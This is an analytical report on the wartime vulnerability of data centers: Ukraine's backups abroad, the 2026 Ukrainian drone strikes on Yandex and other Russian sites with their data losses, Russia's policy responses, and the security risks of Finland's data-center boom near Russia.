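The Associated Press credits Ukraine's storage of critical data in allied European countries with limiting the damage from Russian attacks. It contrasts this with Russia, which keeps its data at home and lost several large data centers to Ukrainian drones in October 2026. The Ukrainian companies Datagroup and Cosmonova both reported that their customers' data was safe, while Amazon's customers in Bahrain permanently lost data. But the Ukrainian companies' backups may have been in other Ukrainian cities, so their experience supports keeping copies far apart, though not necessarily in another country. Some companies did start moving data out of Ukraine after the September strikes.

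Cosmonova's case also shows that a backup alone can't keep a live service running. The company kept its customers' data but still had to shut down its site, which took several television channels off the air. A live broadcast depends on equipment that receives the signal from the studio and passes it on to transmitters, cable companies and apps. If that equipment stops, the broadcast stops too, even if copies of past programs are stored abroad. A channel can avoid this by paying for a second set of equipment elsewhere, ready to take over at once, and separate lines to both sets, but this costs much more than storing files.

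Local network hubs are even harder to replace. Internet providers connect to one another at exchange facilities, buildings where their cables meet. Crazy Network used such a facility in Kyiv, and the strike on it cut off customers in Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi, some 200 to 300 km away. Households also depend on their provider's equipment nearby. If a missile destroys that equipment, a household can't open the land register even if the register is still running in Germany. Sybiha said that the strikes had also disrupted air-raid warnings on mobile phones.

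Earlier in the war, a state-owned operator of Ukraine's power grid moved its systems to Microsoft's cloud before a strike hit its data center, according to Microsoft's *Old assumptions won't protect us*. The move preserved the systems, but staff still had to connect them to the grid. They drove around the country with satellite dishes on their cars to keep the grid in balance.

Distance also matters for services that need quick answers. A signal takes at least 15 milliseconds to travel from Kyiv to Frankfurt and back. This delay is unnoticeable when someone opens one page of a register, but it adds up when a program makes many requests in sequence. If a pension program in Kyiv looks up 1,000 records one after another in a Frankfurt database, the lookups take at least 15 seconds, compared with about half a second if the database is in the same building.

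The usual remedy is to move the program along with the data, so that only the results have to cross the border. PrivatBank did this with its 270 applications. This works less well for programs that have to react instantly to events in Ukraine, such as a fault on the grid. Those programs have to run close to the equipment they control, and much of Ukraine is within range of Russian drones.

Ukraine's safeguard is the large number of such systems. The country has thousands of internet providers, and the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov thinks Russia is unlikely to be able to cut off the whole country. Losing a hub affects one district or one company's customers, and others can carry some of the traffic. The Gulf states, by contrast, had a few large sites that served whole national economies. Ukrainian providers must still pay to repair or replace what they lose, and will probably pass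 on the cost.

On September 25, the government decided on further protection for communications sites but gave few details. Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi spoke of protecting sites directly, looking for "unconventional solutions" and planning for the worst case. The Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft plan for cloud services, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, lists strikes on data centers, cyberattacks and a lasting shortage of electricity as threats.

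### Dependence on foreign companies and governments

Estonia's data in Luxembourg is immune from search and seizure under a treaty between the two countries, but most of Ukraine's data abroad seems to be in commercial clouds under ordinary contracts. Copies in Ukrainian embassies are safer from seizure because the host country's police may not enter. Ukraine's cloud law requires state bodies to put their contracts under Ukrainian law and take disputes to Ukrainian courts, but a court elsewhere can still give the cloud company orders. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) points to the CLOUD Act, an American law under which investigators can demand data from American companies wherever the servers are.

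Ukraine's main safeguard is encryption. The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Деякі питання забезпечення функціонування державних інформаційних ресурсів* (2022), issued in December, requires authorities to encrypt confidential data in their backups and allows only the Ukrainian side to hold the keys. An authority also needs approval from the Security Service of Ukraine to put data abroad, and the service has ten working days to answer. State secrets and official-use information must stay in Ukraine.

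A foreign court that seized an encrypted backup could not read it, but encryption protects a live register, such as Estonia's, less well. On the day parliament passed the cloud law, Ukraine's human rights ombudsman warned that it did not regulate the protection of personal data in clouds (Ukrainian Parliament Commissioner for Human Rights, *Верховна Ради України ухвалила ЗУ «Про хмарні послуги»*, 2022).

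Encryption also doesn't protect against the company or its government withdrawing the service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google suspended or cut back their business in Russia after the invasion, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo describe, and Russian customers who relied on them had to find other providers. Ukraine benefited because the companies sympathized with it, but it had no treaty that obliged them to help.

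In Snyder's terms, Ukraine's danger is abandonment, mainly by the United States. In October 2026 President Trump agreed with President Putin to import Russian diesel, which shocked Ukraine and its allies. The deal did not involve cloud services, and there is no sign that Washington has threatened to cut them off. But a Ukrainian official deciding where to keep the population register would have to allow for American policy changing within a few years. Storing the data in Europe does not remove this risk if an American company runs the servers. Copies in embassies and on government servers in several countries would reduce the risk, though they would be harder to turn into working services.

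The dependence may well outlast the war. The law of March 2022 required authorities to bring their systems and backups home within six months after martial law ends. In February 2025 the government adopted a resolution that lets data stay abroad, according to Fedorov. A resolution cannot normally override a law, so parliament may have to settle the matter. PrivatBank's head of IT, Mariusz Kaczmarek, has said the bank intends to stay in the cloud after the war. Staying makes sense while Russia can still reach every Ukrainian data center. But customers can end up paying permanently for services that companies gave away in 2022, and changing suppliers gets harder as customers build more systems around one company's software.

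The companies also decide which products to keep offering. AWS will end support for Snowball devices in its commercial regions on December 31, 2026. After that, a government in Ukraine's position would need another way to move petabytes of data across a border quickly.

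## Russia's data centers under Ukrainian attack

In October 2026, a few weeks after Russia began its campaign against data centers in Kyiv, Ukraine started attacking Russian data centers. Ukrainian drones hit five sites in eleven days and disrupted banking, taxis, deliveries and court hearings. Ukraine had kept copies of important state data in allied countries since 2022, while Russia had required much of its data to stay in the country.

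### Where Russia kept its data

Russia had 181 data centers in February 2026, according to figures from the brokerage BCS cited in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) gives a November count of only 111. The strikes did not close 70 sites, so the two counts probably use different definitions of a data center. Both articles place most of the industry around Moscow and St. Petersburg.

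Russia's main data localization law, which took effect in 2015, requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside the country. Government systems face stricter rules. The 2015 law allowed a second copy abroad and does not cover non-personal data, so ABC News's description of the policy as keeping all data at home is slightly too broad. But parliament later tightened the law, and a Russian company that kept everything in the country avoided a lot of legal trouble.

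By 2023 some companies were considering moving data from the Moscow area to sites east of the Ural Mountains, partly because drones had attacked the capital. In late August 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operator fails to protect it. Some data center operators had already begun to shield the equipment outside their buildings, Antoniuk reports. Russia was trying anti-drone nets, metal barriers and smoke screens at other sites. The oil company Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that many such defenses could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris.

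### The October strikes

Ukraine's main target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex runs a search engine, a taxi service, maps, email and a cloud business, Yandex Cloud, which had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. Ukraine also struck sites serving Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. The table takes its dates from ABC News and the condition of the Yandex sites from *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026).

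| Date in 2026 | Company and site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Partial shutdown |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Extent of damage undisclosed |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Extent of damage undisclosed |

Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six data centers. On the day of the first attack, Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reported that Yandex had five. Six is the better figure because Antoniuk (2026) gave it four days later, in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, and the Associated Press and Meduza also count six. The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of what Amazon's site at New Carlisle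 can supply to its computers.

At first it was unclear whether Ukraine had been aiming at the Sasovo data center or at the machine-tool factory it occupies part of, which Britain had sanctioned for its links to Russia's defense industry. Within days, President Volodymyr Zelensky acknowledged that Ukraine was attacking Russian data centers and called this a response to Russia's strikes on Ukrainian ones. The hits on Kaluga and Vladimir also made it unlikely that drones had struck the Sasovo data center by accident.

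The internet-monitoring group NetBlocks found that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal on October 8. Users first had trouble with Yandex's file storage and documents. Problems then spread to its email and to outside companies, including Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon and T-Bank, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* (2026). In some homes, Yandex's voice assistant and smart devices stopped working. Commercial courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) adds that government agencies that rely on Yandex were affected.

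There is less evidence about the later targets. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) links to a report that all of Sberbank's systems were running normally after the strike on Balakovo. The Associated Press found widespread trouble with banking and other services that month, but Yandex's outage could have caused much of it. Sberbank also used Balakovo for AI, so it could have lost computing power there without customers noticing problems with their accounts.

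### Why planning for one loss was not enough

Yandex had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers. If the six had equal capacity, it could cover the loss of one by keeping each five-sixths full. With three sites gone, the other three could carry at most 60% of that load. To carry the same load after losing three sites, Yandex would have needed eight sites of that size, each five-eighths full.

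An engineer planning only for accidents would have had little reason to pay for eight sites. Suppose each site has an independent 1% chance of a disabling accident each year. There are 20 ways to choose three sites out of six, so the chance of losing three in the same year is about 20 × 0.01³, or 0.002%, which is once in 50,000 years. But an attacker who succeeds at one site learns that its drones can get through, so it has more reason to try the next.

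The sites in Kaluga, Vladimir and Sasovo are all within about 600 km of Ukraine, and Kaluga is only about 300 km away. Long-range drones can easily cover these distances. The sites were far enough apart by the industry's usual standards, at roughly 220 to 370 km from one another, while Amazon keeps the zones of a region within 100 km of each other. Moving them further apart would have helped only if at least one had also been much further east.

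After the fire in Sasovo, Yandex moved work to its other data centers, which it said were running normally, though customers could not always start new servers there. Meduza suggests that the move may explain why outages kept spreading through the day. The next morning, Kaluga was on the list of damaged sites. Similarly, in March, Amazon's customers in the UAE moved from one failing zone to another that soon lost power.

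After the strike on Vladimir, Yandex advised customers not to rely solely on switching between parts of its own cloud. It had already arranged for three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to help customers move their data and services, Antoniuk reports. Nine days after news of that arrangement, drones hit the data center serving VKontakte, which belongs to the same group as VK Cloud. Nothing suggests that Yandex's customers had moved into that building, but switching to another provider within Russia clearly did not put them out of range of drones.

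### The data that Yandex could not recover

On November 10 Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of cloud customers' data and that the other 2.84% was permanently lost. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, about ten times as much data as Amazon helped move out of Ukraine. This estimate assumes that the 2.84% is a share of all data in Yandex Cloud. The Moscow Times interprets it as a share of only the data affected by the strikes, which would make the loss smaller.

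Whether a customer's data survived depended largely on how the customer had stored it. Yandex had long kept several copies of ordinary uploaded files in separate availability zones and updated every copy when a file changed. But many companies rent virtual machines, simulated computers that run on part of a real server, and customers were responsible for backing up the disk of each machine. Yandex sold a service that kept backups at several data centers, but some customers had other backup arrangements or none.

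Yandex blames the permanent data loss on badly damaged equipment and on customers who had no backups on its platform. It says customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. This account suits Yandex because it puts much of the responsibility on customers, but it matches the division of duties the company published before the strikes. According to ServerNews, Yandex has since begun turning on backups by default for every new virtual machine, though customers can opt out.

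Individual customers may have fared much better or worse than the 2.84% average. A large bank with backups may have lost nothing, while a small shop that kept its orders and accounts on one machine in Sasovo may have lost them all. Such a shop would also struggle to get compensation. Yandex waived all cloud fees until the end of October, but on October 10, between the second and third strikes, it changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drones and other attacks.

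Yandex's shares fell by more than 3% on the day of the first strike, and at the end of October the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Experts interviewed by the newspaper *Kommersant* thought it would take about six months to replace the damaged equipment, while most of those interviewed by the Associated Press expected it to take months, if not years.

### The supercomputers

Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers. Lyapunov and Chervonenkis were in Sasovo and Galushkin was in Vladimir, so the strikes shut down the buildings that housed all three. Yandex did not disclose for more than two weeks whether the supercomputers had survived. During that time, Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks had set Russia "far behind in the AI race".

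On October 26 Yandex said that none of its three supercomputers was damaged and that it had moved them all to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The company told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that it plans to keep them apart from now on (*"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках*, 2026). It can do this because each is a separate cluster that works without the others.

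The claim that the machines are intact comes from Yandex, which had good reason to reassure investors, but it is believable. A data center stops when it loses power or cooling, even if the fire never reaches the hall with the chips, and a company would have little reason to reinstall wrecked machines. Smoke or water may have damaged some parts without Yandex mentioning it. How soon the machines start working again will be better evidence, but Yandex gave no date, according to Vesti's *"Яндекс" перевез свои суперкомпьютеры на новые площадки* (2026), a report by Russian state television.

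If Yandex is right, it lost months of training time, and Klimarev was too pessimistic. Losing the chips would have been much worse, because American export rules leave Russia almost no legal way to replace them. Smugglers can supply some, but at a higher price and in uncertain numbers.

The move also suggests that computers are easier to rescue than the buildings they are in. Yandex had removed its supercomputers within 18 days of the first strike, while replacing other equipment was expected to take half a year. But Yandex could not use the supercomputers until it found a site with enough power and cooling. By October 14, the digital ministry had helped the company look for extra sites, according to a headline accompanying Govorit Moskva's *«Яндекс» объявил о перевозке своих суперкомпьютеров в новые места* (2026).

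### Whether localization made Russia easier to damage

Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia's infrastructure was relatively easy to take down because it was all inside the country. He also blamed thin air defenses. The evidence from Yandex supports the air defense explanation better than the one about location.

Russia's data localization law explains almost none of the permanent data loss. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools kept everything, even though all of its data centers were in Russia. Russia is large enough that a company can obey the law and still keep a backup far from the war. Novosibirsk, in Siberia, is about 2,800 km from Moscow, while Estonia's backup in Luxembourg is about 1,600 km from Tallinn. A strict localization law is much more dangerous in Bahrain, where the main island is about 50 km long and no two data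 centers can be far apart.

The data localization law may have done more to prolong the outages. Thousands of companies suddenly needed somewhere else to run their software, and the law kept a Russian bank, for example, from moving its customers' records to rented servers in Frankfurt. Such a move would have been difficult even without the law, because the big American cloud companies had already pulled back from Russia and Western sanctions restricted what other companies could sell there. Yandex once had a sister data center in Finland, but its Dutch parent company kept it when it sold the Russian business in 2024. By 2026, even if Russia had repealed the law, its companies would have had far fewer foreign hosts to choose from than Ukraine's did.

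Air defense clearly mattered, since drones got through to five sites in eleven days. A light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center, so a defender has to stop nearly every drone. If Ukraine sends 20 drones and the defenders have a 90% chance of shooting down each one, the chance that they stop all 20 is only 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Russia also has to spread its defenses over refineries, airfields, warehouses and cities across the world's largest country. Better defenses might still have saved only some of the sites. Iran damaged two data centers in the UAE, even though the country has about one two-hundredth of Russia's area and had American air-defense systems.

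Russia's dependence on a few large companies best explains why so many services failed together. The sites Ukraine struck held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, by an estimate Trapnell cites, though they were no more than about 5% of its data centers. Although the rest of the capacity was untouched, Russians could not book taxis or open their email. They depended particularly on Yandex, whose software could not run on another company's spare servers without weeks of work. Russia had hit more companies in Kyiv, but most were small, and a failure at one usually affected only its own customers.

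Localization may also have contributed to this concentration by giving domestic companies an advantage over foreign ones. Sanctions and the departure of Western cloud companies had the same effect. These influences are hard to separate, but if Russia had had twenty medium-sized cloud companies under the same localization law, it would probably have suffered less disruption in October.

### A reserve for the state

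After the first strikes, Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, said his ministry and the defense ministry were discussing how to protect Yandex's sites. Putin responded more broadly on November 2 with a decree that requires private data centers to reserve a tenth of their available space and computing capacity for the state and gave owners ten days to comply. A special government commission decides when the state needs the reserve, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026).

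This reserve would not quite have covered the October losses. If the strikes disabled 11% of Russian capacity, and every remaining data center were private and set aside a tenth of its capacity, the reserve would equal 8.9% of the original total. It would be smaller if "available" means only unused space. Unless the owners have servers in the reserved space, the state will also have to bring its own.

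Because the reserve is spread across many places, Ukraine could not destroy it with a few strikes, as it could a single emergency data center. But most of it is presumably around Moscow and St. Petersburg, where most of the capacity is. Government systems will also share buildings with ordinary businesses, and if the armed forces are among the users, Ukraine will have a stronger legal argument for attacking those buildings.

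Private customers get no such guarantee, and may find it harder to rent space after a future attack because the state has first claim on a tenth of it. They will probably also pay more. Before the October strikes, Nikita Tsaplin, head of the hosting company RUVDS, warned that physical defenses would significantly raise the industry's costs and eventually its prices.

Yandex is distributing its cloud over a growing number of new, independent sites in Russia's regions, according to ServerNews. The online retailer Wildberries did much the same with its stock after Ukraine struck several of its large warehouses. Smaller sites are less efficient to run, but an attacker gains less from destroying one.

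### Coal regions and disused mines

The Russian government also plans to build data centers much farther from Ukraine. Putin has ordered a construction program for the coal regions, especially Kemerovo in southwestern Siberia and Yakutia in the far northeast. The government must approve the program by the end of 2026 and send its first progress report by January 15, 2027, according to Vesti's *Путин поручил утвердить программу строительства ЦОДов в Сибири* (2026).

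The order came out of Putin's September trip to Vladivostok, before the first strike on Yandex, although Trapnell describes it as following the Ukrainian attacks. The original motive was therefore probably economic. Electricity is getting scarce around Moscow, demand for AI is growing, and the coal regions have fuel and land to spare. The strikes gave the government another reason to go ahead.

Kemerovo is about 3,300 km from Ukraine, several times as far as any of the sites hit in October. That distance does not protect it completely. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack an air base in Irkutsk, which is even further east. But such an operation takes months to prepare, so Ukraine could not repeat it every night.

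A signal needs at least 30 milliseconds to travel from Moscow to Kemerovo and back, so a bank in Moscow would have to let its backup there run slightly out of date to avoid a noticeable slowdown. AI training would suit the coal regions better, if Russia can get the chips.

Shadayev also wants data centers to go underground. He told a conference that they "need to dig in" and that the government preferred this to moving them abroad. Kemerovo's governor, Ilya Seredyuk, has suggested using abandoned mines, which he says would provide natural cooling as well as protection. Eldar Murtazin of the Mobile Research Group estimates that a data center in an old mine could cost two to five times as much as one on the surface, partly because the owner would have to pump out groundwater and find people willing to work there.

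At the upper end of this estimate, a company could build five ordinary data centers for the price of one in a mine. In Siberia, the five ordinary centers would probably be the better investment, since few drones can get there and a single attack is unlikely to destroy them all. A mine makes more sense for a site that has to be near Moscow or for records that the state must not lose. Some Russian experts have proposed underground sites in the Urals and the Murmansk region, which have many mines. Murmansk is an odd choice for avoiding danger, because it borders Norway and Finland, both NATO members, and Ukrainian drones have already reached its air bases.

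These were still plans on December 1, when Shadayev said the government was looking at places with available gas or coal power and would offer the projects to businesses, according to Vesti's *Шадаев заявил, что бывшие угольные разрезы можно использовать для дата-центров* (2026). The former coal mines he had in mind are open pits. A pit may come with land and a power line, but it has no rock overhead, so a data center in one would need much the same defenses as any other.

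### Which countries could hold Russian data

The decree of November 2 also loosens Russia's rules on keeping data in the country by allowing the use of data centers abroad, if the government commission approves and the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency, consents. The permission is temporary, according to *Rusya'da yurt dışındaki veri merkezlerinin kullanımına izin verildi*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu. Ukraine had made a similar exception within three weeks of the invasion, while Russia did so only after fires at its own data centers.

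The decree leaves the choice of country to the commission. Most states with large data center industries support Ukraine, so Russia would have to look mainly among its partners. Belarus and Kazakhstan are natural candidates because both border Russia and belong to its military alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, and to its customs union.

Belarus is politically the more dependable of the two. It let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory in 2022 and relies on Moscow for money and protection. It also has plenty of electricity from a Russian-built nuclear plant. But Minsk is less than 300 km from Ukraine, closer than Kaluga. A data center there would be safer than one in Kaluga only if Ukraine held back for fear of bringing the Belarusian army into the war. This extended deterrence would be weak, and Ukraine might decide that a site full of Russian government servers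 was worth the risk.

Data centers in Kazakhstan would be safer from drones, since its capital, Astana, is about 2,300 km from Ukraine. But Russia could be less certain of Kazakhstan's government, which has refused to recognize Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory and tries to stay on good terms with China and the West. Hosting Russian companies on a large scale could also make it harder for Kazakhstan to get advanced AI chips under the American rules of November 2026. In Snyder's terms, Kazakhstan would risk entrapment in Russia's war, and Russia would risk abandonment if Kazakhstan gave in to American pressure.

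China has far more computing power than either and is well out of Ukraine's reach. But no treaty binds it to defend Russia, and its big cloud companies have customers in countries that enforce sanctions. Russia would also be giving sensitive records to a stronger neighbor with very capable spies. The FSB might well object, even while the two governments are friendly.

Estonia could choose Luxembourg from about twenty countries that also belonged to NATO and the EU and had no intention of taking its data. Russia has treaty allies too, but Belarus, the nearest, is within range of the same drones, and Kazakhstan, which is further away, has carefully avoided involvement in the war. Kemerovo is about 1,000 km further from Ukraine than Astana is, and Russia can build there without another government's permission. This may be why Shadayev would rather build underground in Russia than move data centers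 abroad.

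## Finland's data center boom beside the Russian border

Companies are building very large data centers in Finland, which is entirely within range of Russian drones. Russia, by contrast, plans to build data centers in Siberia, far from Ukrainian drones. Finland shares a border of about 1,340 km with Russia, which it considers the main threat to its security, and joined NATO in April 2023 because Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland's data center market has grown by 57% since 2024, according to research by the property company Savills cited in ITPro's *Google announces €13 billion infrastructure build-out in burgeoning European data center hub*.

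### The sites and their distance from Russia

In September 2026 Google announced that it would spend €13 billion in Finland over two years, its largest single investment in Europe. The company came to Finland 15 years ago, when it converted a paper mill in Hamina, on the Gulf of Finland, into a data center cooled with seawater. The new money is for Hamina, three towns further north, and power projects. In *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*, Google vice president Bikash Koley (2026) attributes the expansion to growing demand for services such as Search, Maps and the AI model Gemini.

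Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power for AI and was formerly Yandex's parent, runs a data center in Mäntsälä. It plans a much larger one in Lappeenranta, which should start serving customers in 2027, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius, Microsoft, and TikTok Drive Finland’s AI Data Center Surge* (2026). Microsoft is building three sites around Helsinki and has a preliminary agreement to buy 190 hectares on the west coast. TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, is due to rent new data centers in Kouvola and Lahti.

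The sizes in the table come from ITPro and Converge Digest. The distances are rough straight-line estimates from each town to the nearest point on the land border.

| Place | Company | Size | Distance from Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lappeenranta | Nebius | 310 MW planned | 25 km |
| Hamina | Google | Part of the €13 billion program | 40 km |
| Kouvola | TikTok | 150 MW | 70 km |
| Kajaani, Vaala and Muhos | Google | Part of the €13 billion program | 110–170 km |
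| Lahti | TikTok | 50 MW at first, up to 128 MW later | 125 km |
| Mäntsälä | Nebius | About 75 MW | 135 km |
| Espoo, Kirkkonummi and Vihti | Microsoft | Undisclosed | 180–190 km |
| Vaasa and Mustasaari | Microsoft | Land only | 430 km |

Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex site in Kaluga, and all these places except the land near Vaasa are closer to Russia than Kaluga is to Ukraine. Lappeenranta and Hamina are also within range of rocket artillery. Moving west would help against artillery but not against drones that fly 1,000 km, because nowhere in Finland is much more than 450 km from Russia.

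Most of the data center capacity proposed in Finland has not been built. Finnish data centers used about 285 megawatts in the spring of 2026, and Converge Digest cites forecasts of 1.5 gigawatts by 2030. Developers have asked the national grid company for connections totaling about 24 gigawatts, well above Finland's record electricity demand, and will clearly not build all of that.

### Why companies chose Finland

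Companies and officials mostly give the same reasons for building in Finland. Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive (2025), a translation of plain-language news from Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, mentions cheap electricity and a cool climate. TikTok's head of public policy in Finland, Christian Hannibal, cited good infrastructure, skilled workers and varied energy sources. Microsoft pointed to existing industry around Vaasa. *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Petteri Orpo called Google's decision "a clear testament to our strengths" and spoke of innovation and research.

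Google's energy contracts show how much power matters. It signed a 22-year agreement to buy up to half the output of a nuclear plant at Loviisa, which would otherwise have closed after 2030, according to the plant's owner, Fortum. Google says the deal keeps about 10% of Finland's electricity supply running. (Loviisa is on the coast, about 80 km from Russia, so moving the servers inland would still leave part of their power supply near the border.)

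A recent tax change helps explain why companies may worry less about war than about electricity. From July 1, 2026, Finland taxes data centers' electricity at the general industrial rate, which adds about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A site that draws 50 MW all year uses 438 million kilowatt-hours, so it pays about €9.6 million more a year. TikTok's site in Lahti starts at 50 MW and costs €1 billion. The expected loss from war would match the added tax only if investors put the chance of losing the whole site at roughly 1% a year. This comparison leaves out lost data and customers, which could be worth more than the building. But an investor who thinks a Russian attack on a NATO member is very unlikely could reasonably worry more about electricity costs.

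EU law gives companies a reason to build somewhere in the EU. TikTok's European data centers are part of Project Clover, a €12 billion program to store European users' data in Europe and restrict access to it from China. Microsoft wants to offer Finnish customers computing and storage in their own country, which requires a site in Finland. TikTok, however, could have met its legal needs in Portugal, so EU law does not explain why it chose a town 70 km from Russia.

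NATO membership is also a weak explanation for Finland's boom, because most EU countries belong to the alliance. Google and Microsoft both started projects in Finland before it joined. Google arrived in Hamina more than a decade earlier, and Microsoft had already begun its project around Helsinki in 2022. Norway has been in NATO since 1949, but its AI data centers are also recent, which suggests that demand for AI and a supply of clean power drove growth in both countries.

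No public evidence shows that Finland's NATO membership decided where Google, Microsoft, Nebius or TikTok built. Google's announcement does not mention NATO or security. The closest thing to evidence concerns Compute Nordic, a smaller British company that plans two AI data centers in Mikkeli, about 100 km from the border. It will accept only customers from NATO countries, and its chief executive calls this important for companies, according to Yle's summary in Ground News' *A Data Center Is Coming to Mikkeli*. This shows that the alliance is useful in marketing, but not that Compute Nordic would have stayed away if Finland had remained neutral.

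NATO membership may still have mattered by keeping investors from ruling Finland out. *Functional electricity infrastructure is the key to attracting investments to Finland*, by the Finnish lawyers Tarkiainen, Kaakkola and Pitkänen, lists a stable security situation among the country's attractions, along with good telecommunications and moderate energy prices. After 2022, a board might have been more nervous about a neutral country with a long Russian border. Evidence for this would be a company that turned Finland down before it joined in April 2023 and came afterward, or an insurer that lowered its prices when Finland joined. Finland also had a minor advantage over Poland and the Baltic states in early 2025, when American chip export rules put it in the top group, but those rules were gone long before Google's announcement.

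Finland's leaders may also have hoped that American data centers would tie the United States more closely to Finland's defense, as Snyder's theory would suggest, but Orpo's public case for Google was economic.

### The argument over electricity

Finnish politicians have argued more about the data centers' electricity use than about their distance from Russia. In June 2026, more than 100 of the 200 members of parliament signed a bill, modeled on Irish rules, that would require data centers to build or buy new power generation to cover their use, according to Demokraatti's *Lakialoite* (2026). After Google's announcement, a citizens' initiative to limit data centers' electricity use collected 50,000 signatures within days, enough to send it to parliament, according to Virtanen's *Kansalaisaloite datakeskusten sähkönkäytön rajoittamisesta etenee eduskuntaan* (2026). In Demokraatti's *Ville Skinnarilta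 aloite* (2026), Social Democratic politician Ville Skinnari proposes automatic environmental reviews for data centers of 50 MW or more, partly because residents near TikTok's site in Lahti are worried.

In October, a Finnish government agency warned Google to stop building data centers in two municipalities by the 23rd, pending a review of the environmental effects, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Η Φινλανδία καλεί την Google να αναστείλει την κατασκευή κέντρων δεδομένων* (2026).

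### Russian bases and the threat of sabotage

In December 2026 Reuters found construction at five or more Russian military sites near Finland, with room for tens of thousands of troops, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Russia already had missiles and drones that could reach every Finnish data center. More troops would increase the danger most at places such as Lappeenranta, which an army could shell or occupy. Barracks take time to fill, especially while Russia is fighting in Ukraine, so they are better evidence of what Russia could do after that war than of its plans for the coming months.

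An open attack would risk war with NATO, but sabotage is harder to attribute, so the alliance deters it less. In September, Finnish intelligence warned that Russian-linked sabotage in Europe had intensified in recent months and that Finland could also be at risk (Daily Sabah, *Finnish intelligence warns of Russian sabotage threat across Europe*, 2026). Around the time Finland joined NATO, its security service had judged that sabotage was unlikely to cripple critical infrastructure in the near future. It considered undersea infrastructure more vulnerable than anything on land, which is consistent with later damage to Baltic Sea cables.

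NATO membership may also have given Russia more reason to disrupt Finland. Two weeks after Finland joined, its cyber security center reported more attacks on Finnish organizations, according to Digital Watch's *Finnish organisations facing increased cyberattacks after NATO accession*. The National Cyber Security Centre Finland (2024) has also received reports of data center break-ins that put information at risk. These cases show that intruders can get into data centers, but they are not evidence of Russian sabotage, since the centre mentions vandalism and theft among the motives.

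A saboteur may be able to disable a Finnish data center without entering it, because these sites rely on substations and power lines outside their fences. Their waste heat gives an attacker another reason to damage them. Microsoft's sites around Helsinki are to supply heat to about 250,000 residents through district heating, which pipes hot water from central plants to homes. Destroying the transformers at such a site in January would stop the servers and cut off a source of heat for part of the city. The effect on homes would depend on whether the heating company had enough boilers in reserve.

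The government is considering physical protection for data centers. In September, Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen asked a group of Finnish and foreign experts to study what AI means for Finland's foreign and security policy. Their November 30 report recommends building hardened data centers, possibly underground, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Expert group urges Finland to build hardened data centres* (2026). The recommendations are not binding, and the government has six months to decide which to adopt.

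The group also wants the government to prepare 50 sites that it could lease to developers. Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026) gives the purpose as faster permits and less environmental damage. Choosing the sites would also let the government decide how much computing it wants within artillery range of Russia, which it now leaves largely to companies and municipalities.

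### Supo's warning about foreign owners

The Finnish Security and Intelligence Service (Supo) considers foreign spying the most persistent risk to the country, reports Alexander Martin of Recorded Future News. In June 2026 it applied this concern to data centers, warning that authoritarian states might use them as tools, according to Yle's summary in Ground News' *Finnish spy agency warns of hidden security threats from data centres*.

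Veli-Pekka Kivimäki of Supo urged municipalities to contact the service before they approve any data center with foreign owners, according to BlackSeaNews' *Разведка Финляндии требует согласовывать строительство IТ-объектов с силовиками из-за угроз РФ*, a second-hand report based on Turkey's Anadolu agency. Finland had about 35 data centers of more than 1 MW at the time, and more than 100 new projects were under way. Supo's concerns were:

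- Chinese law can force companies to cooperate with the state, which could send data where Finland does not want it to go.
- A foreign state could use computers in Finland to get around sanctions and limits on technology exports.
- Data centers offer opportunities for illegal cyber espionage. A spy who works through a server in Finland may, for example, look like an ordinary Finnish user.
- Towns could come to depend on a foreign company's waste heat.

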